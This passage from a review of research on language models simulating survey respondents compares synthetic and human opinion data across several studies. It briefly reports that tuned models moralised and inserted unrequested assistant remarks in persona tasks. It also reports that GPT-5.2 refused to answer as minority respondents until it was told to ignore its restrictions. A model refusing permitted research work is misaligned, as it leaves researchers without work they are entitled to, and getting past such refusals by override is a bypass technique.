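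A synthetic respondent should also be about as consistent as a person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares repeated answers to the same questions. People who answered twice, ten days apart, switched to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases. Respondents simulated by a Qwen model with existing persona methods switched in 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A researcher who surveyed such a panel before and after a campaign would find changes of opinion that the campaign had not caused.

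### Whole respondents

A synthetic sample can match a real group on every question taken separately and still combine the answers in ways that no real member does. Suppose half of a group supports both gun control and abortion rights, and the other half opposes both. A program that draws each answer independently reproduces the 50 percent support on each question, but half of its synthetic respondents support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the real group does.

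Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed the respondent coverage gap to find such failures. They treat each person's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two points is the average difference over all the questions both people answered, with each question scaled from 0 to 1. For every human, they find the nearest synthetic respondent and record the distance, then take the 95th percentile, which only the 5 percent of humans with the poorest matches exceed. Finally, they divide by the same figure for the distance from each human to the nearest other human:

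coverage gap = *d*₉₅(human → nearest synthetic) / *d*₉₅(human → nearest other human)

A value of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the group as well as a second human sample of the same size would. Higher values mean it leaves out some kinds of people.

The data came from 2,594 Americans in the World Values Survey and 5,453 in the 2024 ANES, with 100 questions from each survey. Kumagae and Kaneko used up to eight traits to define 730 groups in the first survey and 603 in the second, and generated 100 synthetic respondents per group. The six language models were gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Qwen3.5-9B, gemma-4-12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B. Kumagae and Kaneko also built three statistical generators for comparison. The first draws each answer separately, in proportion to how often people in the group gave it. The second, a latent class model, splits the group into two types of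 people, each with its own answer frequencies. The third, a copula, reproduces both the group's answer frequencies and how strongly each pair of answers is related.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws from human totals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

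In these main settings, every language model did worse than independent draws, which ignore connections between a person's answers. But the statistical generators had a large advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human answers used in the test. When the generators were refitted to 100 other people from each group, the language models still did worse, except that Llama tied with independent draws on the ANES.

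Older measures do not detect this failure. Independent draws match every answer distribution by design. They also scored 0.994 on the correlation measure from *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the human sample scored against each other. That measure correlates group averages, so shuffling answers among the members of a group does not change it.

Measuring the distance in the other direction, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest human, shows how a model fails. Llama's respondents were unusually close to real people but clustered around typical ones, so other people had no close match. On the ANES, gpt-5.4-nano, Qwen and gpt-oss instead produced combinations of answers far from any human's.

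Several changes narrowed the gap:

- **Full answer history.** The main prompts included at most three of the synthetic respondent's earlier answers. Including all of them lowered the gap for every model on both surveys. Gemma then clearly beat independent draws on the World Values Survey (1.113 against 1.161 in the smaller set of groups used for these tests), and Llama did so on the ANES (1.156 against 1.266).
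- **More reasoning.** At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-5.4-nano fell from 1.390 to 1.253 on the ANES.
- **Stronger models.** On the ANES, gpt-5.4 reached 1.262 and gemini-3.1-pro 1.250, both slightly better than independent draws. On the World Values Survey, gemini-3.1-pro did worse than its cheaper sibling.
- **Calibration.** Adjusting the simulated answers to match the human totals on each question brought all six models below independent draws, but this requires the human totals.

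Changing the temperature made little difference, and no setting beat the copula. The ranking also depends on using the 95th percentile, which focuses on people who are hard to match. At the median, three of the six models beat independent draws on at least one survey. These models cover typical respondents fairly well but miss unusual ones, which matters more to a researcher studying dissenters than to one estimating an average.

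### Matching the measure to the use

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that no single score can show whether a synthetic sample is good, because different uses need different properties. They distinguish three kinds of validity. Predictive validity concerns individual answers and matters for filling gaps in a survey. Distributional validity concerns the average, spread and shape of the answers, and matters when a study needs to show how much people disagree. Substantive validity concerns group differences and relationships between variables, which most social research studies.

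The tension between predicting individuals and reproducing the spread has a mathematical cause. If *Y* is an answer and *X* a person's traits, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term is variation between people with different traits, and the second is disagreement among people with the same traits. A program that predicts each person's expected answer reproduces only the first term, so its answers vary too little even if it predicts as well as possible. This is why the conventional models in the European test varied too little. The most accurate one reproduced only 48 percent of the real spread in general attitudes to AI, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

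Da Silva and colleagues combine their measures into one score because they think a synthetic population needs all three properties at once. The mean score is 0.24 when they multiply the measures and 0.45 when they average them, so it depends heavily on the formula. The separate measures are more informative for someone choosing a model for a particular job.

### Checks that need no large human sample

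Some errors are visible without a survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, on a six-point scale, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men average 2 and women 4, the overall average cannot be 5. It has to satisfy

average = *q* × men + (1 − *q*) × women

for some share *q* between 0 and 1. The weak test requires this for most claims on a topic, and the strong test requires the same *q* for all of them, since the share of men in the population does not change from claim to claim. The researchers tried 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt. Only 12 passed the weak test at a threshold of 80 percent of claims, and only 19 passed the strong test. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) proposes a similar check on counts: a model that estimates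 100 Black men and 102 other men should not estimate 300 men in total.

A silicon sample automatically passes the weak and strong tests if its overall result is a weighted sum of its groups' results. The tests matter when someone asks a model directly for both the average view and the views of groups.

Neumann and colleagues also tested models against two expectations that any informed person would have. Men and women should agree that the claim "A circle is round" is harmless, and they should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models, the newest being GPT-5-mini from 2025, met both expectations. Some failures were minor. GPT-4.1's gender gap on the obvious claims, for example, was statistically significant but only 0.12 points. Passing such checks proves little, since a model can be consistent and wrong, but the checks are cheap, and failing them is a reason to stop before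 paying for a large survey.

### What a fair test compares against

A score also needs a baseline, which is the result of a simpler method. A fair test includes at least three baselines: last year's poll, the population average, and a simple regression on demographics.

When opinion moves slowly, it is hard for a model to beat last year's poll. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) allows a rough comparison for two habits that changed fast. Gemini's estimate of AI use was 26.2 points above the 2024 survey but only 7.3 points above the 2025 one, which implies that use rose by about 19 points in a year. Gemini was therefore closer to the 2025 figure than the 2024 survey was. Use of short-form media rose by about 18 points, but Gemini's estimate was 58 points below the 2025 figure, so the 2024 survey was much closer.

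Comparing the models with the population average shows whether the personas add anything. Da Silva and colleagues used that average distribution as the prediction for every cell, and it was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. An accuracy of 0.83 is therefore no evidence that a model captures how groups differ.

A regression on demographics shows how well a persona's traits can predict a person's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey. A logistic regression predicted 62.2 percent of individual answers correctly. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics got 58.9 percent, as did the best language model. On World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, the table got 38.8 percent, while the models got between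 17.0 and 24.9 percent when they had to give a single answer. When asked for percentages instead, the same models came close to the overall American distributions, with divergences of 0.011 to 0.023.

Regressions and lookup tables learn from human answers to the test question, while the language models do not receive those answers. Chen and colleagues could draw on half of a pool of 14,704 Americans, far more than most pollsters would have for a new question. A fairer baseline would use only as many human answers as the pollster could afford to collect. If a question is entirely new, none of the three baselines exists. A language model may then provide the only estimate, but nobody can measure its error.

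## The opinions a model gives when no group is named

A persona never contains everything that bears on an answer. A model given the description of the Ohio woman can infer a lot about her likely view of the president but almost nothing about her view of zoning rules or gene editing. It still assigns probabilities to the answers, and the less the persona helps, the closer these stay to the model's default opinions, which are the answers it gives with no persona. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of a group supports a policy and the model's default is 80 percent support. If the persona moves the model only halfway from its default to the group's real figure, the synthetic group will show 55 percent support.

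### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) examined whose views models' default answers resemble. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, with answer distributions for US adults as a whole and for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all from early 2023 or before, so the scores are out of date, but later studies still use the definitions.

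For each question, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the answer letters, set refusals aside, and compared the result with a group's answers using the normalised Wasserstein distance *W*. They defined two quantities:

representativeness = average over questions of 1 − *W*(model without persona, group)

steerability = average over questions of the best 1 − *W*(model with the group's persona, group)

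Steerability is calculated using whichever of three ways of writing the persona works best for each question: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. This makes it a generous measure, because the best wording is chosen after the human answers are known.

The table compares the representativeness of davinci, a base model (one that has only been pretrained), with that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback.

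| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The earlier model's opinions were closest to those of moderates and poorer people, while the later model's were closest to those of liberals and richer people. But the later model was further than the earlier one from every group, though the gap grew least for liberals. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

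The raters may explain part of the shift. OpenAI had described the people who rated an earlier model as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. All nine models represented people over 65 poorly, as they did widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. Santurkar and colleagues caution, however, that OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model kept much the same profile as its base models, so training on feedback does not always cause the shift.

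Personas helped only modestly. On 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, most models moved closer to the opinions of the group in the persona. They moved by similar amounts for all groups, so the groups that a model had matched badly were still matched less well than the others.

A model that barely responds to the question can also get a high representativeness score. The small base model ada scored highest with all five ideological groups, yet it was the only model whose score generally did not improve when it was given a persona. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models split their answers almost evenly among the options. Such a split is never very far from any group's answers, and it is closest to those of groups that are themselves divided.

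### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models, now long out of date, on 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

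When given no persona, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. On some questions, it favored one answer more strongly than respondents in any country did. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of respondents in the United States, 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia chose the economy.

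When the researchers asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model's answers moved toward those of people in that country, sometimes far past them. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8 percent with no country named and 73.9 percent with Russia in the prompt. The Russia prompt also produced a figure of 0.5 percent for "morally acceptable", which 42.1 percent of Russians choose. The model's explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox morality. Durmus and colleagues saw this as a cultural stereotype and suggested that the model had learned a superficial association between a country and a set of values. A default that is too liberal can therefore become a persona answer that is too conservative, so researchers cannot predict from the default alone which way a synthetic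 group will err.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people in the matching countries, but language can still change a model's answers considerably. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to four models in English and two forms of written Chinese, and the answers clustered more by language than by model.

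### What instruction tuning changes

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies. If 60 percent of the writers of some sentence end it with "support" and 40 percent with "oppose", a model that gives "support" the probability *p* has an average log-loss of

−0.6 ln(*p*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training on human ratings has a different target. If raters give the two answers average scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the expected score is

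*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₂

and whenever *r*₁ is larger, even slightly, this is highest at *p* = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps *p* below 1, but the pressure is still toward a single answer. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement that exists among real liberals.

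OpenAI's base and tuned models may differ in more than their tuning, so OpinionQA could not isolate the effect of tuning. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. Argyle and Busby, who worked on the founding study, also worked on this one.

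In the first experiment, each persona combined a trait with an attitude, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and the model had to state that person's opinion of the group. About 40 percent of the tuned models' replies moralised, and two-thirds contained remarks made as an AI assistant. Given the same prompts, the base models did either in only about 1 percent of replies. Telling the models explicitly not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced these remarks, but nearly a quarter of replies still had them. Even with that instruction, the tuned models were almost 20 percentage points less likely than the base models to give an opinion that fitted the persona. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9 percent of the tuned models'. The gap in fitting the persona nearly vanished when the groups were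 political parties, which is reassuring for partisan polling.

The second experiment repeated the founding study's four-word lists about Democrats and Republicans, using personas based on 1,322 survey respondents. The tuned models followed instructions better than the base models. Four of the six tuned models wrote four words and stopped, while five of the six base models kept writing after the four words, sometimes repeating the persona's background until they ran out of space. The tuned models' lists were also closer to human lists in how often they mentioned social groups, and in most cases they revealed the simulated author's party about as clearly as human lists do.

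The base models' lists were more negative in tone than people's, and the tuned models' lists were more positive. Both people and base models used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats, but tuning removed most of this difference. A researcher measuring hostility between parties would therefore miss much of it with a tuned model, while a base model may give no usable answers when the task requires choosing from a fixed list. Lyman and colleagues recommend testing both kinds of model on the task at hand, but companies usually offer only the tuned versions of the leading commercial models.

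### Machine bias

OpinionQA suggests that a model's errors favor certain people, such as educated liberals. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) rejects that explanation. Models given demographic personas made large errors and showed too little variation on each topic, but the direction of the error varied randomly from topic to topic. The preprint of *Machine Bias* contrasts this account with the views that models represent people well and that they carry the biases of particular social groups.

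The low variation helps to explain why the direction shifts. If a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, it seems to represent whichever groups hold opinions close to that answer, and these may be quite different groups on the next question. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the original results, including those for a model called Mixtral. On a question about happiness, the median distance between two of Mixtral's simulated groups was 0.033, compared with 0.115 between two real groups. The team then tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Simulated groups differed too little in 43 of 52 combinations of model, question and elicitation method, including all those on happiness and political ideology. They differed too much in the other nine, which concerned religious attendance or social trust.

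How a pollster can correct a synthetic poll depends on which account is right. If a model always leaned 5 points to the left, the pollster could measure the lean once and subtract it from every result. But if the direction changes with the topic, the correction for one question can't be used for the next, and the pollster needs human answers to each new question.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Only one of the four questions in the machine bias study was about political ideology, and a model could lean consistently left in American party disputes while making errors in no consistent direction on happiness or trust. OpinionQA's own results also show inconsistency across topics. The group that best matched a model overall was its best match on only 39 to 62 percent of topics, and text-davinci-003, despite its liberal answers on other subjects, gave answers closer to those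 of conservatives on religion.

### The political lean of current models

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 place most models left of center. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the largest test with human judges, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Because the judges assessed written answers, the result does not depend on making a model pick from a list. However, it measures how the answers look to readers,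 not how they compare with public opinion.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models in role-played scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The paper reports two scores for Grok, −22.7 and −7.81, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from zero because Grok's answers varied so widely. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that other studies also disagree about Grok, with some placing it in the left-leaning majority and others to the right.

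Researchers disagree about where the lean comes from. Santurkar and colleagues point to human feedback, but *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an analysis by Ceron and colleagues, who found that most of the political text used in pretraining and later training leaned left. Developers' choices may matter too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download.

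A model that leans left by default can still portray a Republican without making them too liberal, if the persona prompt is strong enough to override the lean. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) used 200 questions about economic and personal freedom to test whether political instructions and example answers could shift a model's views. Recent frontier models shifted reliably in the expected direction, while small and older ones did so weakly or erratically. OpinionQA's 2023 finding that models were hard to steer may therefore be partly out of date, although shifting a model in the right direction is easier than matching what a real group thinks.

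### Why forced choices can mislead

Many studies of political lean use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social one. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that rewording the prompt or training a model on further text could significantly change its score. Training on politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, moved the scores about as much as training on political text, so they doubt that the test measures anything like a political view in models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the larger instruction-tuned models landed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass on multiple-choice questions, but the paper does not treat this as proof of a stable preference in every model.

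A forced choice can also record an opinion that the model's full reply contradicts. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, its reply selected "depends on the situation" but included a statement that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments. A program that reads only the letter of the selected answer counts this reply as a moral position.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether a model's political lean on a questionnaire carries over to concrete decisions. Barmettler, an independent researcher, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and matched their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow center-left region, regardless of where their developers were based. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48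 real referendums and asked for a yes or no. The eight models in the final comparison agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more often than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less often on the referendums.

Another possible explanation for the Swiss result is that the models had memorized the outcomes of the votes, which took place between March 2021 and March 2026 and were probably often covered in the training text. GPT-5.4 matched the popular outcome in 97.9 percent of cases. Since Switzerland's center parties are usually on the winning side, a model that had memorized the results would look centrist whatever its political lean. Memorization cannot explain why Grok and Mistral voted no on 94 and 83 percent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike. Mistral also gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half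 the time. A left-right score would not show either pattern, and either could distort a synthetic poll on a ballot measure if the personas included little about the issue.

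## Accuracy for parties, races, ages and their combinations

A persona that names a party, a race and an age is meant to move a model's answers from its default opinions toward those of the group. In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested this in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) by comparing digital twins with Pew's own surveys. Smith reports that the twins estimated national opinion poorly and did especially badly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The results also changed with the AI model.

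Pew has a stake in this outcome because its work depends on interviewing people. Two days before the test came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Verasight, which sells human surveys, has published more detailed figures for individual groups. Academic studies find many of the same errors, but also some conditions in which models do fairly well.

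### Trump approval by race and age

Presidential approval should suit a language model, since people write about it constantly and party predicts most of the answers. In a 2025 test for Verasight, Morris asked several OpenAI models about it, using 1,500 personas copied from a real poll. The models' average error across the answer options ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had the lowest error, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with the poll.

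| Group | Answer | Poll | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | Disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Black | Disapprove | 70% | 85% |
| Other race | Disapprove | 60% | 40% |
| Young people | Disapprove | 68% | 76% |
| Age 30–44 | Approve | 37% | 47% |

GPT-4o-mini portrayed Black adults and young people as more hostile to Trump than they are, and people aged 30 to 44 and those in the "other race" category as more favorable to him than they are. These errors partly cancel out in the national figure, which is only 5 points too high.

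Across the race and age groups, the average error was 8 points. Two of Verasight's later reports on the same test put the average subgroup error at 10 points or more. Morris and colleagues give an error of roughly 15 points for Hispanic respondents, which is also hard to reconcile with the original report, where the gap in Hispanic disapproval is only 4 points. Chance may explain much of the error for the smallest groups, which reached 30 points, since a group of 20 people has a margin of sampling error of 22 points. The figure for Black adults is more reliable. If they made up about 12 percent of the poll, or 180 people, their margin would be about 7 points, half the size of the error.

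GPT-4o-mini also misclassified about 20 percent of Trump's opponents as supporters and about 20 percent of his supporters as opponents. If these errors were random, they would shrink the differences between groups. A group with 80 percent approval would drop to 68 percent in the simulation, and one with 20 percent would rise to 32. But the gap in disapproval between Black adults and the whole sample grew from 15 points in the poll to 25 in the simulation, so the errors must have depended on race.

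The models almost never answered "don't know". This matters little for presidential approval, where only 3 percent of the real respondents chose that answer, but a lot for unfamiliar questions. Morris also asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes, a proposal from a debate that began after the model's training cutoff. In the poll, 28 percent favored limiting the rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent did not know. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent. Its estimate of support is still too high if the undecided are left out, because only 39 percent of the real respondents with an opinion favored limits.

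Morris tested a possible remedy by adding 50 randomly chosen personas to the prompt, along with those people's real answers, but the estimates got worse. The correlation between real and simulated subgroup results fell from 0.93 to 0.81, and the error in the national figures rose from 4 points to 6. The 15-point error for Black adults had occurred even with the higher correlation.

### More information and more topics

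For Verasight's second test, reported in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) also gave the models each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs and official record of whether they had voted in 2024, and told the models to reason step by step. They compared four combinations of model and prompt on three questions, and a different combination was most accurate on each. One came within a point of the real result for the 2026 congressional vote but was the least accurate on Trump approval. A pollster who picks a combination because it reproduces an election could therefore make other estimates less accurate.

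Even with all the extra facts, GPT-5's estimate of opinion on deporting undocumented immigrants was off by 11.3 points, and the errors for subgroups were larger. Giving the models people's views on tariffs helped them match individuals but did not fix the totals, perhaps because the models assigned undecided people to the wrong side.

Pollsters and market researchers submitted the questions for Verasight's fourth report, and 2,000 adults answered them in December 2025. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer the same questions as if it were each respondent. They had to tell the model to ignore its restrictions to get answers for members of minority groups. The average error over 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points. By topic, it ranged from 12.1 points for politics to 23.4 for health care.

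The smallest errors on individual questions were 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable and 3.4 points on whether capitalism works for the average American. Opinions on these questions follow party lines, and the personas included each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. The largest errors were on beliefs and experiences that vary among people with similar demographics. GPT-5.2 was off by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees and by 30 on personal experience of inadequate medical care. Morris and Leff left questions that told people to select all the answers that apply out of the averages because the results were so poor. GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40 percent of human respondents had chosen.

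Verasight's published crosstabs for this survey show how much the errors can vary between groups, even within one question. The survey asked 1,000 people how often they had found it easy to get the health care they needed in the previous six months. This table gives the share who answered "always" or "usually".

| Household income | Real | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 77% | 35% |
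| $100,000–$149,999 | 85% | 88% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |

When GPT-5.2 simulated answers about easy access to care, it turned an 11-point gap between the poorest and richest households into a 96-point gap. A researcher relying on those answers would have reported that no poor household gets care easily. The simulated age gap was almost exactly right. Actual respondents over 65 were 17 points more likely than those under 30 to report easy access, and the simulated difference was 16 points. But the model underestimated easy access by about 37 points in both age groups.

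GPT-5.2 also reversed a party difference and made it five times as large. Asked how often they unplug from all their devices for an hour, 50 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans said rarely or never, but the simulated figures were 7 percent and 47 percent. On another question, all 1,000 synthetic respondents, regardless of party, race, age or income, called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in the job market. Among real respondents, 43 percent gave that answer, and 30 percent of Black adults called a degree "extremely important", compared with 16 percent of white adults.

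### Asking about the group instead of its members

The more favorable evidence comes from asking models to forecast a whole group's answers. Gong and colleagues took 84 questions on political issues from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five categories), gender (two) and race (white or non-white). For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. For comparison, the model also answered each question 20 times as a member of the group.

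The requested percentages had an average normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.090 from the real ones, compared with about 0.20 for the repeated single replies. With the usual normalisation, 0.090 on a question with two options means an error of 9 percentage points. The single replies did worse mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. This helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous, when the requested percentages were sometimes too spread out.

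Gong and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effect of the group from that of the question. Accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between white and non-white people. It did differ by ideology, and was lowest for conservatives. The error in the average answer was 0.065 higher for very conservative groups than for moderates, a large gap given the overall average error of 0.147. Pew's digital twins and GPT-4o-mini, two quite different methods, were both less accurate for people on the political right.

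The model predicted the average opinion of moderates better than that of any other ideological group. In the founding study, GPT-3's guesses about individual independents were near random. The two results are compatible because a model can match a group's average without predicting its individual members well.

Errors in requested percentages are partly predictable, which is an unusual advantage. Gong and colleagues trained a second regression to estimate the model's accuracy from the wording of the question and the group, then tested it on questions not used in training. It explained 53 percent of the variation in the overall distance but only 27 percent of the variation in the error in average opinion. The same approach failed completely for single replies. A pollster could use the model where the regression predicts a small error and interview people where it predicts a large one. Training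 the regression requires human answers to many other questions, which large public surveys already supply.

The result for race is weaker than it looks because the non-white category combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other Americans. In Verasight's first test, estimated Trump disapproval was 15 points too high for Black adults and 20 points too low for people of other races. A study that pooled the two groups might have found almost no error. GPT-4o-mini's training text ended in October 2023, seven months after the survey data came out. Gong and colleagues think the text probably didn't include results for these exact groups, but they could not rule out that it included summaries of the survey.

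### Is the model better than the national average?

A model's estimate for a subgroup should at least be more accurate than the average for the whole population. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, applied this test to three leading models, using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects including health, crime, technology and values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Overall, the models' estimates for these groups were less accurate than the survey average.

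On Verasight's question about access to health care, 78 percent of people overall said that they always or usually got care easily. Applying that figure to all four income groups gives an average error of about 5 points, while GPT-5.2's average error was over 30 points. The groups differ so little on this question that a model could do only slightly better than the overall figure, but much worse.

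The model and the poll's overall figure are closer in accuracy when groups clearly disagree. On Trump disapproval, the overall figure of 55 percent misses young people by 13 points, while GPT-4o-mini missed them by 8. Both miss Black adults by 15 points, in opposite directions. Parties differ far more than this on most political questions, so a model that gets only each party's side right will usually beat the overall figure there. Ratto's groups did not include parties, so the finding should not be extended to them.

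The models Ratto tested were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differ most. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services, the opposite of what GPT-5.2 did with income and health care. Ratto also found that different models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question. An agency that relied on one model to learn who struggles to get a service could overlook a group in need or see a crisis that doesn't exist, depending on the model and the question.

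### Parties

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft from January 2026, tested about 30 models on party groups. They used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which has 17,673 respondents, and chose that year so that the models' training text would probably cover it. The best models predicted 72 percent of individual answers correctly. To judge such figures, Shor and colleagues calculated the proportionate reduction in error:

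PRE = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / *E*₁

*E*₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority's answer, and *E*₂ is the number the model makes. The best score was 0.35, so even the best models made only about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority's answer.

The table gives the median error, in percentage points, for five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 that estimated support for a policy. Most are the smaller, cheaper versions their makers offered.

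| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Every model tested except GPT-5 mini had its largest error for Republicans. Some of that error may reflect real change in Republicans' views, since models trained on text from as late as 2025 were compared with what Republicans thought in 2021. Differences between developers do not seem to explain the error, because Grok, which some studies place to the right of its rivals, did worse on Republicans than most of them.

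Gemini 3 Flash had one of the most accurate toplines but the second-largest error for Republicans of any model tested. A campaign that checked it against national polls would have judged it among the most trustworthy models available, yet its party figures were typically off by 20 or 33 points. These errors are easy to miss because the topline is the figure most people can check.

Shor and colleagues ran regressions that predicted each policy opinion from a person's traits, first with the real answers and then with the simulated ones, to see how the models reached their answers. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. This fits the results from Verasight. If a model mostly gives the answer of a typical Republican or Democrat, it will do well on restricting protests and badly on zoning, and it may give Democrats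 and Republicans different phone habits.

The order of the facts in a persona also affected the answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an old model, the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. For 13 of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest estimates of support were more than 10 points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life varied most, from 21 to 41 percent. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was never more than 4 points, so most reorderings changed the result far less. Some of the variation may also come from the model's ordinary randomness. Still, a pollster who runs a survey once can't tell whether the order was typical, and two pollsters with identical data could publish noticeably different figures.

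### Rare combinations

People whose traits point toward different answers, such as Black Republicans, are called cross-pressured. Pollsters would especially like synthetic samples of these groups because pollsters can seldom find enough members to interview. Shor and colleagues tested several combinations of party with race or gender, again using GPT-3.5. The errors here are means over the 30 policies, so they differ from the medians in the previous table.

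| Group | People in survey | Mean error (points) | Majority side correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
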